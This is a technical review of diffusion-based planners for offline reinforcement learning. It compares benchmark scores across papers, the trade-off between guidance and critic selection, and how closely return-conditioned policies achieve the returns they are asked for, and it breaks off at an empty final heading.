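Decision Diffuser came first on four of the nine locomotion datasets. On HalfCheetah medium-replay it scored 39.3, below CQL (45.5) and Diffuser (42.2) and less than three points above plain imitation. On Hopper medium it scored far above the other methods in the table but below the 95.4 of MOReL, which learns a model of the environment and plans cautiously where that model is unreliable.

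Hopper medium also accounts for most of the lead over Trajectory Transformer. Without that dataset, the averages would be 82.1 and 81.1.

Ajay and colleagues report error margins only for Decision Diffuser, and these imply a standard error of about 0.9 for its locomotion average. If Trajectory Transformer's average is equally uncertain, Decision Diffuser's lead of 2.9 points is about 2.4 standard errors, which would normally count as a real difference. However, the guidance weight varied by task, and if Ajay and colleagues chose it by comparing scores, the reported scores are somewhat too high.

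The Kitchen lead over CQL is clearer, at nearly 10 points. Ajay and colleagues attribute it to long-term credit assignment, the need to connect a reward with actions taken many steps earlier. They had no Kitchen scores for Diffuser or Trajectory Transformer. Lu and colleagues later listed Diffuser, the most closely related method, at 54.1, which would make the lead over it about seven points.

The size of a planner's lead over older methods also depends on which published scores a paper uses for those methods. Lu and colleagues list CQL's locomotion average as 63.9, while Ajay and colleagues list it as 77.6. For Walker2d medium-replay, the two figures are 26.7 and 77.2. The lower figures probably come from an older release of the dataset.

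### Guidance or state-only planning?

Decision Diffuser replaced Diffuser's return predictor with classifier-free guidance and stopped generating actions. To separate the effects of these changes, Ajay and colleagues ran CondDiffuser, which makes only the first change, on the three Hopper datasets. They also ran CondMLPDiffuser, which doesn't plan because it denoises only the current action, given the current state and the requested return.

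| Hopper dataset | Diffuser | CondDiffuser | CondMLPDiffuser | Decision Diffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | 107.6 | 111.3 | 105.6 | 111.8 |
| Medium | 58.5 | 66.3 | 54.1 | 79.3 |
| Medium-replay | 96.8 | 76.5 | 66.5 | 100.0 |
| **Average** | 87.6 | 84.7 | 75.4 | 97.0 |

On average, changing the guidance lowered the score by 2.9 points, and removing actions from the plan raised it by 12.3. The new guidance helped on two datasets, as Ajay and colleagues point out, but it lowered the medium-replay score by 20 points. Planning only states then raised that score by more than 20. On medium-expert, all four versions score above 100, and the choice between them hardly matters.

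Even the gain on the medium dataset is doubtful, because it depends on a score of 58.5 for Diffuser. Lu and colleagues list 74.3 for Diffuser, which is higher than CondDiffuser's 66.3.

These experiments therefore support state-only planning much more strongly than classifier-free guidance, at least on Hopper. They do not test a state-only planner with a return predictor or with no guidance, so the table does not show how much classifier-free guidance adds to a state-only planner.

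### Changing one component at a time

Lu and colleagues filled that gap in 2025 with a much larger study, training and evaluating more than 6,000 diffusion models. They first searched for the best overall combination of components, by grid search and by hand. Then they changed one component of that combination at a time and measured the effect on Kitchen, AntMaze and Maze2D.

The winning planner, Diffusion Veteran, generates 50 plans at each time step, all starting from the agent's current state, with no label and no guidance. A separate network, the critic, estimates the return of each plan, and the planner keeps the plan with the highest estimate. An inverse dynamics model then supplies the action. The critic learns by ordinary regression to predict the discounted rewards that followed a recorded sequence of states.

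For the mazes, Lu and colleagues also changed the reward. The agent receives −1 at every time step, so faster routes have higher returns.

**Stride.** Decision Diffuser plans a state for every time step, while Diffusion Veteran can skip steps. The stride is the number of time steps from one planned state to the next. For the same amount of computation, a plan of 32 states extends 31 time steps ahead at a stride of 1 and 775 at a stride of 25.

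| Stride | Kitchen | AntMaze | Maze2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.5 | 57.8 | 142.4 |
| 2 in Kitchen, 5 in the mazes | 81.3 | 29.6 | 149.2 |
| 4 in Kitchen, 15 in the mazes | 83.8 | 79.4 | 163.6 |
| 25 | – | 83.2 | 160.9 |

Longer strides generally raise scores, but not consistently. In AntMaze, a stride of 5 halved the average score and cut the score on one large-maze dataset from 72.4 to 2.6. Lu and colleagues recommend trying several strides.

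**Actions.** In Kitchen, at a stride of 2, the planner scored 81.3 when it generated only states and 58.3 when it also generated actions. In AntMaze, at a stride of 1, it scored 57.8 with states only and 44.2 with actions. In Maze2D, at a stride of 5, the version with actions scored slightly higher, at 162.0 compared with 149.2 for states only.

Lu and colleagues replaced the convolutional U-Net of Diffuser and Decision Diffuser with a transformer, in which every planned state can directly influence every other. The transformer did better on eight of the nine datasets. In Kitchen, its first layer put most weight on states about 25 time steps away, whatever the stride. Convolutions have difficulty capturing dependences of that length.

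However, the size of the transformer's advantage over the U-Net is hard to judge. In Kitchen, at a stride of 4, the transformer scored 83.8 and the U-Net 24.6. Diffuser and Decision Diffuser both use a U-Net and reached 54.1 and 61 on the same tasks, so Lu and colleagues' U-Net was probably a poor fit for Kitchen, which would exaggerate the difference between the architectures. In AntMaze, at a stride of 15, the U-Net scored slightly higher, with 81.1 against 79.4.

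Further experiments suggest that model size is part of the explanation. On Adroit, a group of tasks in which a simulated hand with about 30 powered joints opens a door, hammers a nail, turns a pen or moves a ball, a U-Net with 16 million parameters failed completely. A U-Net with 63 million averaged 67.8, close to the 69.5 of a transformer with 2.6 million. The transformer's average rose from 23.3 with one layer to 69.5 with two, but was 68.1 with three.

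### Guiding one plan or choosing among fifty

Lu and colleagues also tried each kind of guidance in place of selection by the critic. They tuned classifier-free guidance separately for each task, with guidance weights from 1 to 6 and requested returns from 0.5 to 1.5, partly because requesting the usual return of 1 sometimes led to unrealistic or unstable plans. The averages below use each method's best stride.

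| Method | Kitchen | AntMaze | Maze2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unguided plan | 64.5 | 68.3 | 58.8 |
| Classifier guidance | 62.3 | 71.3 | 127.3 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 88.6 | 57.1 | 93.5 |
| Best of 50 unguided plans | 83.8 | 83.2 | 163.6 |

Selection scored highest by a wide margin in Maze2D and AntMaze, but about five points below classifier-free guidance in Kitchen. In AntMaze, classifier-free guidance did worse than no guidance at all. Its scores also varied erratically with stride. On the largest Maze2D task, it scored 15.1, 29.6, 174.6 and 42.0 at strides of 1, 5, 15 and 25, while selection stayed between 168 and 204.

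In Kitchen, Lu and colleagues' guided planner scores 88.6 and Decision Diffuser scored 61, although both condition on a return and apply classifier-free guidance to a state-only plan. The difference must therefore come from the network, the stride, the tuning and the other details, not from return guidance. In AntMaze, however, the same kind of guidance lowered the score of Lu and colleagues' planner by 26 points compared with selection.

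Lu and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on how much near-optimal behaviour the recordings contain. An unguided model generates good plans about as often as they occur in its training data. If a fraction $p$ of its plans is good, the chance of finding at least one among 50 is

$$1-(1-p)^{50}$$

With $p=10$ per cent, the chance that at least one sampled plan is good is 99.5 per cent, and the critic only has to pick it out. The chance falls to 39 per cent with $p=1$ per cent and to 5 per cent with $p=0.1$ per cent. Guidance doesn't rely on drawing a good plan by luck, because it shifts every plan towards higher returns. When good plans are common, this shift helps little and may push the plan into states absent from the recorded data.

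The evidence for the hypothesis is suggestive but thin. Lu and colleagues plotted the returns recorded in each task family and found many near-optimal values in Maze2D and AntMaze but mostly poor ones in Kitchen. However, they left failed runs out of the AntMaze plot, so it shows how good the successful runs are but not how common they are. The three task families also differ in many ways besides data quality, such as task length and number of joints.

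The Adroit experiments are a better test because each task has two datasets. The "expert" dataset contains runs of a policy that solves the task. The "cloned" dataset is half human demonstrations (25 of them, copied 100 times) and half runs of a policy that imitates them. If the hypothesis is right, selection should have a larger advantage on the expert data. On average it does, leading 115.4 to 111.7 on expert data and trailing 23.6 to 23.8 on cloned data.

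Selection's lead over classifier-free guidance on expert data comes entirely from the hammering task, where selection scored 125.8 and guidance 106.7. Without that task, guidance would be ahead on expert data too. A direct test would vary only the share of good runs in one task's recordings and compare the two methods at each level.

### Too many candidates

Selection also has a weakness, because the more plans the critic compares, the more likely it is to overestimate at least one of them. The maximum over actions causes the same problem in value learning, although here every candidate at least comes from a model of the recorded behaviour. *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ki, Oh and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with its own implementation of Diffusion Veteran.

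| Number of plans compared | Locomotion | Kitchen | AntMaze | Maze2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.2 | 52.9 | 71.0 | 39.7 |
| 5 | 80.4 | 71.4 | 79.1 | 125.4 |
| 10 | 81.2 | 75.5 | 79.0 | 141.9 |
| 50 | 83.0 | 74.8 | 79.9 | 158.5 |
| 500 | 83.8 | 67.2 | 75.0 | 164.2 |

Five candidates bring most of the benefit. When the number of candidates rose from 50 to 500, the Kitchen average fell by 7.6 points and the AntMaze average by 4.9, as the argument implies. Locomotion and Maze2D scores continued to improve slightly, so the critic seems reliable enough on those tasks to choose among hundreds of plans.

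Ki and colleagues propose to do without the candidates. Every diffusion plan starts from random noise $x_K$, and with a deterministic sampler the noise fixes the finished plan $g(x_K)$. They leave the diffusion model alone and learn which starting noise leads to good plans. A small network, given the current state, outputs the mean and spread of a new noise distribution $p_\psi$, and training maximises

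$$\mathbb E_{x_K\sim p_\psi}\big[V(g(x_K))\big]-\alpha\,D\big(p_\psi,\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

Here $V$ is the critic's estimate and $D$ measures how far the new distribution has moved from the standard one. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, limits how far the planner can shift towards high estimates, just as penalties in other offline methods keep them close to recorded behaviour. Since both distributions are Gaussian, $D$ has an exact formula. A second critic learns to rate the noise directly, so training doesn't have to backpropagate through all the denoising steps. The agent then needs only one plan per action.

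Prior Guidance averaged 84.6 on locomotion, 81.3 in Kitchen, 83.4 in AntMaze and 164.6 in Maze2D. Diffusion Veteran scored lower in all four when Ki and colleagues ran it themselves. The results that Lu and colleagues published for Diffusion Veteran (83.5, 83.8, 83.2 and 163.6) are practically the same as those of Prior Guidance, and a little better in Kitchen. Prior Guidance's clear advantage is speed, because it generates one plan where Diffusion Veteran generates 50. It also adds a setting to tune, $\alpha$, for which Ki and colleagues tried six values.

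### Scores that change from paper to paper

Lu and colleagues report a score of 94.0 for Diffusion Veteran on Kitchen partial, while Ki and colleagues obtained 76.2 with an implementation intended to follow the same design. The two used different strides: Lu and colleagues' score used a stride of 4, and Ki and colleagues list a stride of 1 for Kitchen. But Lu and colleagues still scored 87.8 at a stride of 1, so stride explains at most about a third of the gap. The margin of 4.3 points on Ki and colleagues' score could explain some of the rest.

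Decision Diffuser's reported scores also vary between papers. On Kitchen mixed, Ajay and colleagues reported 65.0 ± 2.8, which Ki and colleagues repeat, but Lu and colleagues list 75.0 ± 0.0. Lu and colleagues' Kitchen figures for Decision Diffuser differ from the original paper's, while their locomotion figures match it exactly, so their row must combine at least two sources. A score of 75 with no variation probably means the arm completed three of the four sub-tasks in every episode.

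In Lu and colleagues' comparison, Decision Diffuser averages 3.0 on AntMaze and Diffusion Veteran averages 83.2. Ajay and colleagues reported no AntMaze results, so the Decision Diffuser score must also come from someone else's run.

Both figures most likely come from *CleanDiffuser* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), a software library that reimplements nine diffusion-based methods, including Decision Diffuser, from shared components. Dong, Yuan and colleagues tested these methods using over 30,000 hours of GPU time. Lu and colleagues built their own planners on the library and took the results of other reruns from it.

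Decision Diffuser's score of 3.0 is a poor measure of what return guidance can do in AntMaze. Lu and colleagues' own planner reached 57.1 with classifier-free guidance. It reached 68.3 with a single unguided plan, and selecting among 50 plans added another 15 points. The choice between guidance and selection therefore does not explain most of the 80-point gap between Decision Diffuser and Diffusion Veteran. Some of the gap may come from the changed reward. The agent receives the original reward only at the goal, so returns give a return-conditioned model little information for distinguishing one failed run from another.

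Rerunning a method can change its score by more than the differences that papers draw conclusions from. Diffusion Q-learning is a diffusion policy, meaning it generates only the next action, and it learns using a Q-function. Its published AntMaze average is 64.6, but Dong and colleagues got 80.5 when they reran it. In their rerun of IDQL, another diffusion policy, the average fell from 75.2 to 59.8.

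This affects one of Lu and colleagues' main conclusions, that planners suit tasks with distant goals and diffusion policies suit locomotion. The claim about locomotion is well supported. Diffusion Q-learning averages 87.9 on locomotion in its own paper and 89.1 in the rerun, higher than any diffusion planner in the comparison. The claim about distant goals is convincing only in Kitchen, where Diffusion Veteran scores 83.8 and the best diffusion policy scores 66.6. In the mazes, the rerun of Diffusion Q-learning comes within three or four points of Diffusion Veteran.

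Running fast evidently doesn't require an agent to look far ahead, which may explain why planners have no advantage in locomotion. Ki and colleagues' version of Diffusion Veteran scored 83.0 there with plans of only four states, while Decision Diffuser scored 81.8 with plans of 100, though the two planners differ in other ways too.

Copying scores from paper to paper also introduces mistakes. Lu and colleagues list a score of 115.3 on HalfCheetah medium-replay for Hierarchical Diffuser, a planner that first generates distant subgoals and then the steps between them. No other method in their comparison exceeds 48 on that dataset. Ki and colleagues list the same 115.3 under Hopper medium-expert, where it is plausible. The error doesn't change the average over the nine datasets, but it would badly mislead anyone comparing methods on HalfCheetah medium-replay.

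The fairest comparison of Decision Diffuser with its successor, Diffusion Veteran, comes from the Adroit tasks, where Lu and colleagues ran both themselves. Decision Diffuser averaged 71.2, Diffusion Veteran 69.5 and Diffuser 58.9. Lu and colleagues tried 35 combinations of requested return and guidance weight for Decision Diffuser on each task, but did not tune Diffusion Veteran for individual tasks. A well-tuned Decision Diffuser can thus match a planner that scores far higher in the published tables.

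However, the 1.7-point lead is no reason to prefer it. The best of 35 equally good settings would exceed their common average by about two standard errors through luck alone. On the expert pen task, where Decision Diffuser's standard error was 3.5, that would be about seven points. The bias would be smaller if the final scores came from fresh episodes. A more fundamental problem is that someone with only a fixed set of recordings couldn't run the 35 trials.

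### What one score at the highest request can show

A D4RL score is an agent's average return at a single setting of the request. A high score shows that the agent performs well in that environment after any tuning, but it doesn't by itself show that the request contributed to that performance.

On Walker2d medium-expert, Decision Diffuser scored 108.8, but plain imitation, which isn't given a requested return, scored 107.5, so this result is no evidence that the requested return had any effect. On Hopper medium-replay, imitation scored 18.1 and Decision Diffuser 100.0, so something in the method clearly picks out the better behaviour. The requested return is the obvious candidate, but it may not explain the whole difference, because a single unguided plan scored 52.4 on that dataset in Ki and colleagues' experiments. Their planner differs from Decision Diffuser in several ways, including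 training that gives more weight to the better runs. The cleanest check would be to compare the same trained Decision Diffuser's scores with and without the requested return.

Even a proven effect at the highest request would not show how the planner responds to other requests. Suppose that three planners receive requests of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, where 1 corresponds to a score of 100. The first scores 25, 50 and 100, and the second scores 100 every time. They are equal on a leaderboard, but only the first would help someone who wanted a robot to walk at half speed. The third scores 25 and 90, then drops to 60 because the highest request produces plans that the robot cannot carry out. Its published score would be 60, although the same network can reach 90.

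## Does the planner achieve the return it is asked for?

Ajay and colleagues requested the highest return for all the D4RL scores they published for Decision Diffuser, so those scores are not enough to establish whether the planner achieves the return it is asked for. There is better evidence for transformer policies, which also take a requested return as input. On many datasets, the return these policies achieve hardly changes with the return requested.

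### Highest return or stated return

Some users want the highest possible return, and they can request any number that produces good behaviour, even if the achieved return is far from it. Others want a particular return, so the achieved return has to track the request across the whole range. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of game developers who want one network to provide opponents for both beginners and experts. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers clinicians, who may want a more cautious treatment for one patient than for another.

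A tracking curve plots achieved return against requested return, which shows how well a method serves the second kind of user. Ideally, the curve follows the diagonal.

Few if any papers on diffusion planners publish tracking curves, which plot achieved return against requested return. Ajay and colleagues include none. *Offline Adaptation of Quadruped Locomotion using Diffusion Models* (2024) sets the requested return to 1 at test time. Lu and colleagues came closest when they tuned Decision Diffuser on the Adroit tasks. For each dataset, they tried requests of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 with seven guidance weights. Those runs are enough to draw a rough tracking curve for each of eight datasets, but the results table lists only one score per dataset.

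### Does the request change anything?

The guidance weight has nothing to amplify if the network's conditional and unconditional noise predictions coincide, that is, if this difference is zero:

$$d_k(y)=\epsilon_\theta(x_k,y,k)-\epsilon_\theta(x_k,\varnothing,k)$$

A network could learn to make the two predictions the same if the rest of its input already shows how the run will go. In a medium-expert dataset, the 20 recent states at the start of Decision Diffuser's table are probably enough to tell whether the medium or the expert policy was in control. The return label would then add little information, and using it would reduce the network's loss only slightly. At test time, an agent that happened to start running like the expert would continue like the expert, even if the requested return were 0.3. Ajay and colleagues did not test for this.

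The test is simple:

1. Choose a state with its history, and fix all the random numbers that denoising will use.
2. Vary the request from 0 to 1 in small steps. For each request, compute $d_k(y)$ on the same set of noisy tables and record its size at several noise levels.
3. Generate a full plan for each request and record the planned next state and the action.
4. Run whole episodes from the same starting states at each request, and plot the average achieved return.

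Even two plans for the same request differ if they start from different noise, so the random numbers need to be fixed. The tables for different requests diverge after the first guided denoising step, so step 2 needs identical noisy tables.

If $d_k(y)$ stays near zero for all requests, the network isn't using the label, and the fix has to be made in training. If the plans change but the achieved return doesn't, the agent may be unable to follow the plans, or the plans may differ only in ways that don't affect reward.

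A small difference from the blank prediction at one requested return does not by itself indicate a problem. The blank prediction describes trajectories of all returns mixed together, so a request for an average return should change it little. Comparing the predictions for a low and a high requested return avoids this ambiguity.

Step 4 takes the most time. At Decision Diffuser's 1.26 seconds per action, seven requested returns with 100 episodes each and 1,000 actions per episode would take 245 hours if run one after another. The 20-step warm start would cut this to about 41 hours.

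### A perfect model can still fall short

A planner may not achieve the requested return even if its network has learned the conditional distribution perfectly. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose a single number $x$ measures the quality of a plan, and $x$ is normally distributed across the recordings with mean 0 and variance 1. The return is $x$ plus noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The user requests a return of 2.

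Among the recordings that earned 2, the average quality is 1 and the average noise is also 1. A perfect conditional model therefore generates plans with mean quality 1 and variance 1/2. When the agent carries out these plans, the new noise averages zero, so the expected return is 1, half of what the user asked for.

Guidance improves on this. With weight $\omega$, the target density is

$$p(x)^{1-\omega}\,p(x\mid y)^{\omega}\;\propto\;\exp\!\left[-\frac{1+\omega}{2}\left(x-\frac{2\omega}{1+\omega}\right)^{2}\right]$$

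Its mean, which is also the expected return, is $2\omega/(1+\omega)$. This is 1 at $\omega=1$ and 1.2 at $\omega=1.5$, and approaches 2 only as the weight $\omega$ grows without limit.

Guided denoising doesn't sample this density exactly. At each noise level, it combines the gradients of two noisy densities, and the product of two noisy densities differs from a noisy version of the product. In this example, the size of the discrepancy has an exact formula. Write $a$ for $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}$, which rises from 0 to 1 as denoising proceeds. The unconditional density remains normal with mean 0 and variance 1 throughout, while the conditional one has mean $a$ and variance $1-a^2/2$. Both gradients are linear in $x$, so for the standard sampler with many small steps the average sample $m$ obeys

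$$\frac{dm}{da}=-\frac{m}{a}+\frac{2\omega\,(2-a\,m)}{2-a^{2}}$$

At $a=1$ the solution is $m=2\,(1-2^{-\omega})$. Because everything is linear, Decision Diffuser's reduced noise would change the spread of the samples but not their average.

| Guidance weight | Expected return under the density above | Expected return from guided denoising |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
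| 1.5 | 1.20 | 1.29 |
| 1.8 | 1.29 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.88 |

At the weights that Ajay and colleagues used, from 1.2 to 1.8, the agent would still miss the requested return by 29 to 44 per cent.

At $\omega=1.5$, the tracking curve from guided denoising is a straight line through zero, the average return, with a slope of about 0.65. Achieved returns are therefore closer to the average than requested ones, so a user who asks for a below-average return gets more than requested.

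In principle, the user could compensate by requesting a higher return. With ordinary conditional sampling, a request of 4 gives an expected return of 2. But only about 2 in 1,000 recordings have a return of 4 or more, so a real network would have few examples to learn from. It is also unknown how much a real planner's achieved return changes with the requested return until someone measures it.

The noise in this example could represent chance in the environment or, equally, rewards that the plan doesn't cover. Decision Diffuser's locomotion plans extend 80 steps ahead in episodes of 1,000. With the discount factor of 0.997 that Lu and colleagues used for locomotion, rewards after the first 80 steps make up more than three quarters of the return at the start of a steady run. A plan can affect those rewards only through the state in which it leaves the robot. The shortfall could therefore arise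 even in a simulator with no randomness.

### When a guarantee exists

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved a limit on the shortfall for an idealised policy. In each state $s$ this policy receives a request $f(s)$. It chooses each action as often as the recorded behaviour did in runs that went on to earn $f(s)$. *Q-value Regularized Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the theorem with three assumptions:

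- **Return coverage.** From every starting state, the recorded behaviour earns the requested return with a probability of at least $\alpha_f$.
- **Near-determinism.** For every state and action, the reward and next state take fixed values, except with a probability of at most $\epsilon$. The starting state may still be random.
- **Consistency.** The request falls by each reward received, so $f(s')=f(s)-r$.

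If an episode lasts $H$ steps and $J(\pi_f)$ is the policy's expected return, then

$$\mathbb E\big[f(s_1)\big]-J(\pi_f)\;\le\;\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_f}+2\right)H^{2}$$

The proof compares each episode with a replay of the same actions in a copy of the environment that has no randomness. The episode differs from the replay with probability at most $\epsilon H$. Because rewards are between 0 and 1, a difference changes the return by at most $H$, so these differences account for $\epsilon H^2$ of the bound.

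The gap between the requested return and the replayed return depends partly on how well the recorded runs cover the requested return. If only a few runs earned that return, a large share of them may have done so by luck.

In a fully deterministic environment, $\epsilon$ is zero and so is the bound. This is because the policy takes only actions from which some recorded run went on to collect exactly the return still requested. Each reward is subtracted from the request, so the rewards add up to the return originally requested.

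The guarantee weakens quickly with even slight randomness. When $H=1{,}000$ and $\epsilon$ is one in a million, the shortfall is at most 12 out of a possible 1,000 if a tenth of the runs earned the requested return. If only one run in a thousand did, the bound is 1,002, which is more than the highest possible return, so it guarantees nothing.

A real network also learns from limited data. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) cites a companion result in which the error bound is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of recordings, so halving the bound would take 16 times as much data.

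Decision Diffuser meets these assumptions poorly, even in a deterministic simulator. A requested return of 1 is at the top of the scale, where coverage is lowest. Returns in tasks like Hopper are continuous, so hardly any two runs have exactly the same return, and the planner has to interpolate between neighbouring values. A guidance weight above 1 moves the samples away from the conditional distribution the theorem describes. The remaining assumption, consistency, fails for a different reason.

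### A request that never changes

Lu and colleagues argue that a fixed target return, such as Decision Diffuser's, becomes wrong as the episode proceeds because the return still available depends on the stage of the task.

Suppose each of the four Kitchen sub-tasks is worth 1 and, for simplicity, there is no discounting. At the start, the best possible return is 4, which corresponds to a label of 1. After three sub-tasks, the best remaining return is 1, a label of 0.25. Conditioning on a label of 1 at that point still requests a return of 4, which no recording has earned from a nearly finished kitchen. The network was not trained on that combination of state and return, so its prediction is unreliable.

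In locomotion, the problem develops more slowly because rewards arrive steadily. With a discount factor of 0.997 and return labels that include rewards only up to step 1,000, a robot running at constant speed still has 82 per cent of its initial return available at step 500 and 27 per cent at step 900.

All this assumes that the label counts only future rewards. If it counts rewards from the whole run, the requested return should stay constant. The network would then need information about how much the agent has already earned, which 20 recent states may not provide.

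Decision Transformer handles the matter by subtraction. At each step, its remaining request is the original request minus all rewards so far. Pei and colleagues use the discounted version,

$$g_{t+1}=\frac{g_t-r_t}{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and an initial request of 2.71, three successive rewards of 1 reduce the remaining request to 1.9, then 1, then 0. A diffusion planner could update its request in the same way, with almost no extra computation, if its labels count future rewards.

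However, subtracting past rewards from the requested return helps only a user who wants a particular return. A user who wants the highest return needs to request, in each state, the best return attainable from that state. After a mistake, the original request minus past rewards will be higher than that. Knowing the best attainable return in each state amounts to having a value function, which return conditioning is meant to avoid. This may be what Lu and colleagues mean by "no trivial solution".

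Lu and colleagues offer this argument as a possible reason why classifier-free guidance did no better than classifier guidance in their experiments. Their scores only partly support it. Classifier-free guidance did best on Kitchen, even though the available return there falls in large steps. The mazes fit the argument better. An agent there loses a point at every time step, so the highest labels presumably belong to states next to the goal and can't be achieved from the start. Lu and colleagues didn't try changing the requested return, which would have tested the explanation directly.

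### Requests beyond the recordings

*Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (Yuan et al., 2023) studies target rewards higher than any in the data, for diffusion models that learn from a large unlabelled dataset and a small labelled one. In its theory, a higher target can raise the reward of the samples, but it also moves them further from the training data, where the model is less accurate.

Yuan and colleagues showed the effect in images by keeping the guidance strength fixed and raising the target from 2 to 10 for prompts such as an astronaut on horseback. The pictures became more colourful and vivid, but their quality declined.

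*Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for the type of guidance that Decision Diffuser uses. Its bound on the gap between requested and obtained reward includes a coefficient for the mismatch between the training distribution and the distribution at the requested reward. The guarantee therefore weakens as the mismatch grows, although the theory doesn't rule out good results beyond the data.

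In the Gaussian example, 10,000 recordings would include about 790 with a return above 2, 23 above 4, and most likely none above 6. A perfect model would extend the straight line to a request of 6, but a trained network could depart from the line there because it has no data to fit.

Neither theory covers an agent that acts on a sample, observes the result and samples again. *Offline Adaptation of Quadruped Locomotion using Diffusion Models* similarly describes the guidance weight as a trade-off between satisfying the request and staying consistent with the robot's dynamics. Raising the weight therefore has a similar effect to raising the requested return, and either can produce plans that the robot cannot follow.

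### What researchers have measured in transformer policies

All the measurements in this part come from transformers that predict actions directly, not from diffusion planners.

Tanaka and colleagues began with a Decision Transformer trained on recordings of a four-legged robot. For every return they requested, the return still to be earned fell almost in a straight line and ended far below zero. The agent collected reward at a nearly constant rate and didn't slow down after earning the requested return.

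"Return-Aligned Decision Transformer" traces the gap between requested and achieved returns to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each input contributes to a transformer's output. The attention weights add up to one, and states received most of the weight, leaving little for the return. The paper's model processes returns separately, through two added components. One attends only to the sequence of returns still requested at each time step. The other rescales and shifts the representation of each state and action by amounts computed from the return still requested at that step.

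The main test used seven evenly spaced return requests within each dataset's range of returns, excluding the bottom and top 5 per cent. On the four locomotion tasks, each of three trained networks ran 100 episodes per request. The error is the absolute gap between achieved and requested return, on a scale where the lowest request is 0 and the highest is 100. The table shows averages over four tasks.

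| Datasets | Decision Transformer | Return-Aligned Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, medium-replay | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Locomotion, medium-expert | 17.3 | 8.9 |
| Locomotion, medium | 28.5 | 20.0 |
| Atari games | 67.2 | 21.0 |

On the medium datasets, Decision Transformer's average error is no lower than that of a policy that ignores the requested return and always earns 50. Such a policy would have errors of 50, 33.3, 16.7, 0, 16.7, 33.3 and 50, which average 28.6.

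On medium-replay it does much better, which suggests that it learns to use the request when the recordings contain a wide variety of returns. A medium dataset comes from a single policy, and its runs differ less in return. The new architecture cannot fully compensate. On HalfCheetah medium, the error went only from 36.9 to 36.3. (The narrow range also stretches the scale, so an error of 36 there may be a small difference in speed.)

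Tanaka and colleagues report overall error reductions of 44.6 per cent in locomotion and 65.5 per cent in Atari. Their introduction gives 54.9 and 34.4 per cent, but the detailed results fit the first pair.

Yang and Zhang use a harsher test. In each D4RL environment, they request returns from the minimum to the maximum in steps of 100, including returns that may be missing from the recordings, and run 30 episodes at each. They measure error as the root mean square gap between the requested and achieved normalised scores. If the requests are spread evenly from 0 to 100 on the normalised scale, a policy that ignores them has an error of at least 28.9.

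Q-Align DT trains a Q-function alongside the transformer. For each training example, it randomly raises or lowers the requested return and checks whether the Q-value of the predicted action moves in the same direction. It applies a penalty only when the Q-value doesn't. This enforces the order of the actions, which is easier for a Q-function to get right than their exact values.

| Method | Average score at a high request | Tracking error |
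|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 76.2 | 21.4 |
| Return-Aligned Decision Transformer | – | 18.6 |
| Q-value Regularized Transformer | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| Q-Align DT | 95.2 | 9.0 |

The figures are averages over the nine locomotion datasets. Q-value Regularized Transformer adds a loss term that pushes every action towards a high Q-value. It scores well, but its tracking error is worse than that of a policy that always earns 50. On Walker2d medium-expert, the error is 63.7, about what a policy would get by running at nearly full speed whatever return was requested. A leaderboard score is therefore a poor guide to tracking, although Q-Align DT does well on both.

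The Return-Aligned Decision Transformer did better than Q-Align DT on two Hopper datasets, with errors of 6.5 versus 10.1 and 8.2 versus 11.7. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, however, Yang and Zhang measured its error at 50.2, whereas Tanaka and colleagues had measured 1.8. The error measures differ, but the range of requested returns more likely explains the gap. Tanaka and colleagues requested only returns that the dataset covers well, while Yang and Zhang probably requested more than twice the return of a typical run. Evidently, a policy that tracks requests well within the range of its data can still miss badly outside it.

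Yang and Zhang also found that their agent, trained on HalfCheetah medium-expert, ran faster when asked for a higher return. They then made it run at prescribed speeds by changing only the requested return, though it had not been trained on this task. It averaged a return of −142, compared with −765 for Decision Transformer and −122 for MACAW, which had been trained on the speed task.

Pei and colleagues leave more of the work to the moment of decision. Their system, Doctor, samples several requests close to the user's, generates one action for each, and estimates the value of each action with a learned Q-function. It then executes the action whose estimate is closest to the original request $g$. They define the value-level alignment error of an action $a$ in context $h$ as

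$$\mathcal E(h,g;a)=\big|\,g-Q^*(h,a)\,\big|$$

where $Q^*$ is the return to expect after that action if the agent then continues as well as the data allow. If every estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, the error of the chosen action is at most $\rho_N+2\epsilon$. Here $\rho_N$ is the error of the best of the $N$ candidates.

For example, suppose the request is 50 and the candidates' true values are 42, 49 and 57, so $\rho_N=1$. If the estimates are accurate to within 3, Doctor could choose an action whose true value is up to 7 from the request. It might pick the action with true value 57 if that action were estimated at 54 and the one with true value 49 at 46, since both estimates are 4 from the request. More candidates would reduce $\rho_N$ but not the estimation error.

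The bound covers one decision at a time. Over an episode, errors may accumulate or cancel out, so Pei and colleagues also measured achieved returns. On the medium datasets, the full system had mean absolute errors of 16.2 on HalfCheetah, 10.4 on Hopper and 12.0 on Walker2d. Without the selection step, the errors were 26.2, 12.9 and 28.6. These are averages over three seeds with margins of 3 to 8 points, so the improvement on Hopper could be due to chance.

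They also removed the highest-return runs from two medium-replay datasets. Doctor's returns stayed closer to the requested returns than Decision Transformer's did, including for requests near the highest return left in the data. Low requests can be harder to meet. In a maze where the agent earns more the closer it is to the goal, requests of 10, 40 and 80 produced returns of 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2. Pei and colleagues present these three runs as an illustration, but the planner clearly missed the lowest request.

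### What would carry over to diffusion planners

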